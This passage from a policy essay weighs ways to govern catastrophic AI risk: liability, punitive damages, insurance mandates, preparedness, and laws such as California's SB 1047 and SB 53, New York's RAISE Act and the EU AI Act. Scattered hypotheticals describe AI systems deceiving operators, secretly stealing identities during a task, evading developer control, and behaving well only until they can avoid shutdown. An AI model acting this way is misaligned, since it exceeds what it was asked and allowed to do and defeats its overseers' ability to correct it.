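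The reply is weaker for catastrophes that humanity would survive. Patients who died waiting for a treatment that a rule had delayed would be lost as permanently as the 20 million people who died in a plague. The reply also assumes that legislatures repeal rules that turn out to be needless. Suppose such a rule costs $200 million a year. With a 20 per cent chance of repeal each year, it lasts five years on average and wastes $1 billion. With a 2 per cent chance, it lasts 50 years and wastes $10 billion. In Technology Liberation Front, Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated. Some may have needed no change, but the figure gives little reason to expect quick corrections.

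Emergency powers sometimes outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency ever since. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards when war broke out in 1939 and kept them until 1952. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, as the act required. These cases are too few to show how often emergency powers are repealed in general, but an expiry date seems to help because officials then have to argue for keeping a power.

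New Humanist applies this to AI. It warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires regular reviews but has no clause ending it automatically. Winter and Bullock would instead prepare for several possible futures by building up the government's ability to oversee AI while keeping its options open. This is sensible if officials mainly gain knowledge, such as how to test a model, but a standing power to seize models or monitor computers is harder to give up.

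Secrecy makes repeal harder still. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended the programme in its original form only in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it. Opponents of encryption controls had an easier task because the rule was public and the government couldn't stop them from organising against it. They could sue, lobby and print an encryption algorithm on T-shirts in protest.

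## Testing liability, insurance and preparedness as alternatives

Critics who expect AI rules to be costly and hard to repeal still need a way to deal with the dangers. They usually propose making companies pay for the harm they cause, having them insure against it, or helping society withstand disasters. All three work reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but a list of rare and enormous ones is a harder test.

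### Sending companies the bill

Suppose a new AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $2 billion of damage. If its developer would have to pay for the damage, the risk costs the developer $20 million on average. A precaution that costs $5 million and halves the risk would cut that average by $10 million, so the developer has a good reason to take it, even if no official knows which precautions work.

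The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability is especially useful when people disagree about risk. Legislators must roughly agree on how serious the danger is before they impose safety rules, whereas courts can wait for an actual injury. A company whose products never hurt anybody pays no damages. Liability should therefore appeal to people who distrust published probabilities of catastrophe.

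But liability still requires someone to estimate the risk beforehand, and that falls to the company. If the developer in the example believes the chance of an accident is 0.01 per cent, halving it seems to save only $100,000, so the company won't spend $5 million to do it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks the most successful AI developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, in which case liability would be least effective for the companies where it matters most.

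How liability affects companies also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts usually interpret narrowly. In Weil's example, when a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, which he prefers, the company pays however careful it was, so it has to consider both questions itself.

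Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies this idea to AI agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user couldn't have known, and the victims may be unable to prove that the developer neglected a particular precaution. The bill would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong for a human, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended that conduct or could have foreseen it. It therefore covers some AI systems that act on their own, but not a model that helps a terrorist, because the terrorist intends the harm.

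### Damage larger than the company

In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines that Anthropic releases a model and somebody uses it for a cyberattack that causes $5 trillion in damage. He puts the company's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit could take everything it has and still leave most of the damage unpaid.

If the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $800 million. They would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that eliminated the danger, although it would save society an expected $5 billion. They would also gain nothing from a measure that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, since either sum would bankrupt them. A plague that killed 20 million people would do $200 trillion of damage at $10 million a life, and the owners would bear 0.4 per cent of it.

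Victims would probably collect much less than $800 billion. An AI company's value consists largely of expected profits, software and the skills of its staff, and much of that could disappear after a disaster.

Liability works better for smaller catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, though several AI start-ups probably could not. As a company's value grows, its owners can also bear more of a large loss. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, at which its owners would have borne only 1.2 per cent of Ball's $5 trillion, compared with 16 per cent at $800 billion.

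### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil proposes a way to hold companies liable for risking catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to reflect the worse outcomes the company had risked.

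One of his examples is a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Nobody could collect $10 trillion after the event, so the courts have to recover the $1 billion through smaller cases.

Suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If the court awards $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the company's expected payment is $1 billion, which matches the risk. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 in 100, the award has to be $100 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it has to be $1 trillion, which is more than Ball's company is worth, so the owners can again ignore part of the risk.

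Weil's example also includes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which adds $80 billion of expected harm. Even if the smaller accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the award for the extinction risk alone would be $800 billion.

The scheme therefore depends on warnings that are fairly common and resemble the catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident might be such a warning, since it did limited damage and a court could ask how much worse it might have been. But a terrorist group might succeed at its first attempt with a pathogen, and an AI system acting to avoid shutdown might behave well until no one could stop it. In both cases, the company would not have paid for the risk before the catastrophe.

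Punitive damages for a small accident reduce the risk of a larger disaster only if the same precautions help prevent both. A company might prevent the small accident with a quick repair that leaves the larger danger unchanged. Weil would therefore impose the heaviest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make the uninsurable disasters less likely.

American law would have to change too. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. If the smaller accident did $100 million of harm, a $10 billion punitive award would be a hundred times that amount.

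The proposal also loses much of liability's main advantage, because a jury has to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He points out that the jury would decide how much risk the developer should have seen in one particular system, which is a narrower question than how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and that the jury could use the way the system failed as evidence.

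He also thinks jury mistakes are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But the errors may not cancel out when estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. If half of all juries would award $10 billion and the other half $1 million, the average award would be about $5 billion, almost entirely because of the more worried juries.

### Why insurers dislike shared disasters

Insurance could remove some of the guesswork by replacing an uncertain future cost with a definite premium today. If the law requires cover, even a developer that thinks a disaster is impossible has to pay the premium.

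Insurers can price risks most easily when they cover many separate ones. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. On average, 100 suffer the loss each year, and the number is nearly always between 70 and 130. An insurer that charges each company $13,000 a year collects $130 million, which is almost always enough to cover the losses.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single flaw has a 1 per cent chance a year of hitting them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the flaw hits. Saving that much would take about 77 years of premiums, and the flaw could hit long before then. Dependence between catastrophes only modestly changes the chance that at least one happens, but it can easily bankrupt an insurer.

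The potential losses are also too large to insure. The biggest companies can buy cover in the low tens of billions of dollars at most, and Trout puts the limit at $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare, roughly an eighth of the $8.5 trillion loss if 850,000 Americans died in a worldwide catastrophe. Existing policies almost always exclude acts resembling war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they don't cover much of the list of catastrophes.

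Insurers have a mixed record of pricing rare disasters. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that nuclear insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. An official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with dangers they haven't considered. He adds that governments didn't foresee the attacks either. Insurance may therefore help with catastrophes that have already been identified, but much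 less with those that haven't.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required insurance against one kind of catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Utilities had been unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe how the law now pays for an accident at a commercial reactor:

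1. The plant's private insurance pays the first $500 million. In 2025 this cost an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This provides about $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent on those payments brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

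Owners pay their shares in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

No American accident has used more than the first layer, so nobody knows how well the scheme would cope with a catastrophe. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. At $10 million a life, the $16.3 billion for one reactor would cover 1,630 deaths, whereas the AI catastrophes on the list would each kill at least ten million people.

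Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that the law gives victims a secure source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not. Trout argues in his 2024 paper that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Victims may therefore do better under a limit well above what the company could afford, if the law also requires the company to buy insurance.

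The scheme probably improves safety. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides the first layer of insurance, inspect the plants and can charge more for those with problems. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the industry body's warnings, the body passed them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

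However, the nuclear precedent does not show that insurance can replace ex ante regulation, because every American reactor also needs a government licence. Trout says that insurance isn't a full substitute for regulation. The nuclear industry also had many reactors to share the cost. If five AI developers each promised $158 million, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion.

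### Compulsory cover for named AI catastrophes

Trout's 2025 article sets out an insurance mandate for AI. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research. His mandate would apply to a few leading developers and have these main features:

- Each developer must carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes.
- The policy can't exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
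- The insurer must have a high rating for financial strength.
- A developer can't use a "pure captive", an insurance company that it owns and that insures only its parent.

The last condition matters because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves, and no outsider would examine their risks.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. By comparison, the average nuclear plant with one reactor pays about 0.2 per cent. Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover. He would encourage AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, he would have the government force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly.

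At $10 million a life, $2 billion of coverage would compensate for 200 deaths, so the mandate would do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Trout wants it mainly because an insurer with $2 billion at stake would study the danger and demand precautions. But the insurer would lose the same $2 billion whether 200 people died or 20 million, so it would have no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also reduce the risk of worse ones, which is plausible for a stolen model but less certain for an AI system that deceives its operators.

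Trout suggests elsewhere that the government could cover the uninsurable part and charge developers a premium based on the risk. The premium would work much like a tax and, like Soares's apocalypse insurance, would require an official estimate of the disputed probability.

Insurers may also struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. They could still set premiums by a company's size and type of business, which would discourage companies from expanding too fast but would not reward care. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover until a company adopts specific protections, as some already do with customers who lack secure logins.

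For a libertarian, this power is the main difficulty. A developer that must have insurance before it can operate faces an ex ante restriction, even if a private company makes the decision. Trout expects one insurer to have a monopoly, and its refusal to cover a developer would have the same effect as a government ban. The mandate may still be better than a licensing agency, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger and has a reason to keep its customers in business.

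### Preparing for harm from any source

Preparedness avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to decide who should pay for an AI disaster. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. Wildavsky also favoured resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor's version includes defences built in advance.

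*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports the case with the history of computer security. The internet let malicious programs spread between computers by themselves and do billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their programs automatically, fixing faults faster and paying people who reported them. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

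For years, some software tools have found security flaws better than any human can, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that society can adapt to AI in the same way. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get help with AI-assisted security tests, which technology companies can already afford. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) gives the more specific example of an AI model that could learn how a power grid normally behaves and warn operators of strange voltages before any equipment breaks.

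Proponents of preparedness recommend defending against biological attacks by better screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and running tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These defences would still work if a new method made powerful models much cheaper to train, whereas a policy that relied on keeping such models scarce might fail.

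The case for preparedness also depends less on the disputed probabilities. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that would kill 20 million people, and a 0.5 per cent chance of an AI-assisted one that would kill as many. A programme that cuts deaths in any pandemic by a tenth would save an average of 200,000 lives from the first danger and 10,000 from the second. Someone who thinks AI adds no danger should therefore still value the programme more than 95 per cent as highly as someone who accepts both estimates. The case for the programme hardly needs the aggregation argument, and members of a government who disagree about everything else to do with AI might still support it.

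Preparedness doesn't restrict AI developers, but it isn't entirely voluntary, because taxpayers must fund it and DNA sellers must screen orders. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reports that American screening requirements do not cover the whole private market. An attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen, so a voluntary scheme leaves a gap. The centre also concludes that preventing biological disasters will take some targeted regulation.

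### What preparedness can't cover

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier adjustments were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites and search engines. People can bear a few days without online shopping, but a catastrophe might happen during a similar period in which attackers could easily disable hospitals or release pathogens. They accept that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and that government tests before release could give defenders more time. Preparedness and a short delay may therefore work better together than either alone.

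They also concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies, whereas a president can order a few AI companies to stop something. It is therefore unfair to compare a well-run resilience programme with a badly run regulator.

Even a well-run preparedness programme could do little about some of the catastrophes on the list. After extinction, no one would be left to recover. Stronger hospitals wouldn't prevent a nuclear war started by a faulty warning, though food stores might save many survivors. A government that used AI to make itself permanent would also control the emergency services.

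Unlike a criminal gang, an AI system acting against its operators might search for weak points continuously, or take over the AI tools meant to protect the grid. Secure networks would still make its task harder, but this catastrophe is the strongest reason for the developer to take precautions before anyone releases the system or connects it to anything important.

The table compares these instruments with a duty that applies to developers before any harm occurs.

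| Instrument | What people must know | Whom it restricts | Which catastrophes it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Who caused a harm that has already happened | Nobody in advance | Those with an identifiable culprit who can pay | Damage beyond the company's value deters nothing more |
| Punitive damages for near-catastrophes | How likely a much worse outcome was | Nobody in advance | Those that follow smaller accidents of the same kind | No warning comes, or the award exceeds the company's value |
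| Compulsory insurance | A rough price for each named danger | Leading developers, who need cover to operate | Those named in the policy, up to its limit | Insurers refuse, or the disaster is far larger than the cover |
| Preparedness | Which defences are weak | No AI developer, but some sellers of DNA and other materials | Mainly plagues and cyberattacks, whatever their source | Governments act too slowly, or nobody can recover from the harm |
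| Ex ante duty on developers | Which precautions work | Every developer the law covers, including harmless ones | Those that lawmakers foresaw and developers can prevent | The duty is useless, out of date or easy to evade |

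## Writing the law: how statutes define and act on catastrophic risk

Legislators who want to place an ex ante duty on AI developers have to write it in terms a court can apply. They must decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how likely that harm has to be, and which causes a developer must look for.

Five texts show the main choices. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text of both, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take their main definitions almost word for word from SB 53. The European Union's AI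 Act of 2024 instead regulates "systemic risk".

The American texts cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which only a few companies can afford. The European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

| Law | Harm that counts | Probability wording | Main duty on the largest developers | Maximum fine |
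|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for most causes, $500 million of damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Don't release a model that poses such a risk | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
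| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in the RAISE Act, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

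### How much harm counts

SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths. The list of catastrophes above uses ten million, which is 200,000 times higher. An explosion at one chemical plant could kill more than 50 people. The legal term "catastrophic risk" therefore covers far more than the mass deaths most people have in mind when they argue about AI catastrophes.

This makes the second premise of the aggregation argument much easier to satisfy. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought AI would more likely than not cause a disaster on roughly this scale by 2050. The statutes cover only some such disasters, but a supporter of SB 53 doesn't need to show that a plague with 20 million victims is likely.

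A low threshold has a practical advantage. A company that looks for ways its model could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen will probably also find most of the ways it could help someone kill millions. The smaller event is also easier to investigate, because it resembles accidents and attacks that have already happened.

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a court would have had to choose a number. The first version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

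### How likely the harm must be

None of the five texts contains a numerical probability. Under SB 53 a risk must be "foreseeable and material", which roughly means that a sensible company could anticipate it and it is large enough to matter. A court could find that a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is material, but the statute doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance would be. The word "foreseeable" also excludes the black swans that worried Kolt.

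SB 1047 relied on the older legal idea of reasonable care. American courts sometimes explain it with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability and L the loss. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $50,000, so it would be careless to skip a repair that costs $20,000, but not one that costs $1 million. If the flaw had the same chance of killing 20 million people, and each life were valued at $10 million, the expected loss would be $20 billion and even a very expensive repair would be reasonable. The formula is an expected-value test and needs no de minimis threshold.

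But somebody still has to estimate P, the probability of harm. SB 1047 would have partly avoided this by letting courts consider how good a developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The comparison helps if some companies are careful, but it won't reveal a danger that they all neglect.

Much of the fight over the bill was about the exact standard developers would have to meet. Opponents claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Brookings calls this a misrepresentation, because the draft at that time asked only for "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty. Legislators later weakened the standard to "reasonable care" anyway.

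New York's first bill was also narrower because, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, the law would cover almost none of the dangers on the list of catastrophes, even though it was meant to prevent such tail risks. Courts often read such phrases more loosely.

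The EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of decision theory. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, though it doesn't specify how to combine them.

### Which dangers the laws name

SB 53 applies to three kinds of incident. In the first, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, the model acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, the model evades the control of its developer or user.

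These three match only part of the list of catastrophes. An attack on hospitals in which a gang directs an AI model step by step seems to fall outside SB 53's definition, because humans are overseeing it. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a nuclear exchange set off by a faulty military warning system probably wouldn't count. Slow social collapse is excluded too, because it doesn't arise from a single incident.

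SB 1047's definition ended with an entry for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which covered dangers the bill did not name. SB 53 has no such entry, which gives developers clearer notice of what the state expects and limits how broadly officials can interpret the law. But its definition does not cover a danger that nobody thought of in 2025 unless the legislature amends it.

The European rules are much wider. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show they comply with the AI Act, names four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. Since the Act mentions harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, a regulator could include some of the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes. A sceptic can fairly object that this mixes catastrophes with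 lesser harms, so the word "systemic" is a poor guide to how bad an outcome would be.

Both Californian texts exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere. This rule is sensible because a law on AI should count only the risk that a model adds, not the whole risk of terrorism. But if a model gathers public facts into a usable plan, a court would have to decide whether that plan was already available "in a substantially similar form".

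### Adding harms and adding probabilities

The American statutes don't let anyone add up the damage from separate incidents. If an AI system carried out 20 unrelated cyberattacks that each destroyed $100 million of property, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach SB 53's threshold. SB 1047 would have counted a series of attacks on critical infrastructure together.

SB 53 is less clear about whether to add probabilities, as the aggregation argument does. Suppose one company's model has a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a qualifying incident through each of the three pathways in the law. The chance of at least one such incident is about 0.9 per cent. Because the definition covers an incident in which a model does "any of the following", a court might ask whether the combined 0.9 per cent is material. But the law doesn't require anyone to calculate that total, and a company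 can set a separate threshold for each danger.

The state laws also don't require anyone to combine the risks from different companies. If ten developers each had an independent 0.9 per cent risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident would be 8.6 per cent, but each developer would assess only its own risk. The example of the 5,000 towns shows the same problem. A state office could combine the assessments it receives, but only if companies expressed them in comparable terms.

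The European code goes further. It asks a signatory to decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. This is the third premise in legal form, though applied to one model at a time. The signatory may express its estimates in words, so it can judge the overall risk without adding the individual risks together.

### What developers must do

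SB 1047 would have restricted developers directly. Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the company could not release the model or use it for much besides training and testing. Each year an outside auditor would check compliance, and a senior officer would sign a statement covering the risk that the protocol might not be enough. Covering that risk addresses Holdren's worry that a safety analysis may contain a serious error.

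Even so, the bill was less precautionary than many critics suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from a group that campaigned for the bill, says developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could order a company to fix a dangerous flaw before either occurred. Fines would have depended on what a model cost to train. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

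SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and when it brings in outsiders. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries about models it uses internally. The law doesn't forbid the release of any model, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, although journalists and rivals can see how little it promised.

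The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These reports could provide the evidence that forecasters lack, but the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 would have covered any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An event like the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt, might qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

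New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They also require large developers to file a statement and pay a share of the administrative costs before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement only looks like a licence.

### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

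The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but he accepted its main premise. He agreed with Wiener, its author, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

Newsom objected to the bill's method. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports his complaint that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. Courthouse News quotes his warning that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a solution based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone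 who believes that AI developers need oversight.

Newsom then convened a group of experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write the group's recommendations into law, mainly transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the group's report gave Wiener the go-ahead to try again.

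The new law doesn't address most of the governor's stated objections. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that writes poems and one that helps to run a power station. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. The law does address his demand for evidence by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the main definitions every year, but SB 1047 also had a procedure for updating its thresholds.

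The law's demands changed most. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still planned to require annual audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not require them. Newsom had asked for "severe consequences for bad actors", but late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. The legislature noted that the leading companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

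Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, whose drafters he credited with restraint. His general views help explain why. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning an early rule can lock society into a bad arrangement that nobody intended. He also ridicules the idea that suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic would be an adequate remedy, and thinks AI companies have some responsibility for preventing well-known kinds of misuse. A law that makes companies disclose what they are doing, but doesn't dictate which models they may release, fits both beliefs.

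New York followed a similar course. Its first bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how negotiators replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

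### Who checks the developers

A company that writes its own framework, assesses its own models and reports on its own compliance can hide a lot. Illinois is the first state to address this by requiring an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

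The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe, and could truthfully approve a company that had kept every promise in a weak framework. The law lets the developer restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on its premises, to reduce the risk that they leak secrets or help someone steal a model.

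As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get a defence against some injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

The original SB 813 would have given companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification. The public may gain more from certification that makes a company careful than from lawsuits that could never pay for a catastrophe. But if companies can choose the most lenient certifying body, they get the protection without becoming any safer. AB 1405, which proposed a register of auditors, offered no such exchange. A register can expose an auditor's conflict of interest, but it can't create reliable tests for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

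### Putting the burden of proof on one side

A proposed law in Hawaii went much further than any of these. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a clause that would have committed the state to the precautionary principle by name. It would have required innovators to show that their products cause no harm, and the state to regulate any activity that creates a substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". A new office would have decided whether and when companies could offer AI tools to consumers.

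This is the strong version of the principle, so Sunstein's paralysis objection applies to it directly. Reason, a libertarian magazine, exaggerates when it says the clause requires proof that a product will never harm anyone anywhere, because the clause also calls for balancing safety and innovation. Still, a developer would have had little idea how much proof the clause required.

Reason makes a similar complaint about SB 1047, quoting the researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares an AI model to a word processor or a web browser and argues that its maker can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for every misuse, but it is weaker against the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor, which required reasonable care and made no violation a crime.

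Montana took the opposite approach with its Right to Compute Act of 2025. When the state restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources in a way that infringes rights to property or free expression, the act requires the restriction to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has since promoted a similar model bill.

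When evidence about a risk is very poor, the burden of proof largely decides the case. Suppose a state wants to ban an open model, and honest estimates of the chance that it leads to a catastrophe range from one in a million to 1 per cent. The government would have to show that the ban was necessary in Montana, while the developer would have to show that the model was safe under Hawaii's clause, and whichever side had to prove its case would probably fail.

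Montana's law allows some precautions. Preventing a plague is surely a compelling interest, and a narrow duty to screen DNA orders barely restricts anyone's right to use a computer. A disclosure law like SB 53 might also survive, because it leaves developers free to train and release their models. Montana's law itself imposes a duty that applies before any harm occurs, requiring anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. But the law would be a serious obstacle to bans on open models and limits on who may own powerful chips, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor expect will keep tightening.

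### Federal policy

American states can regulate AI developers only as long as Congress lets them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute.

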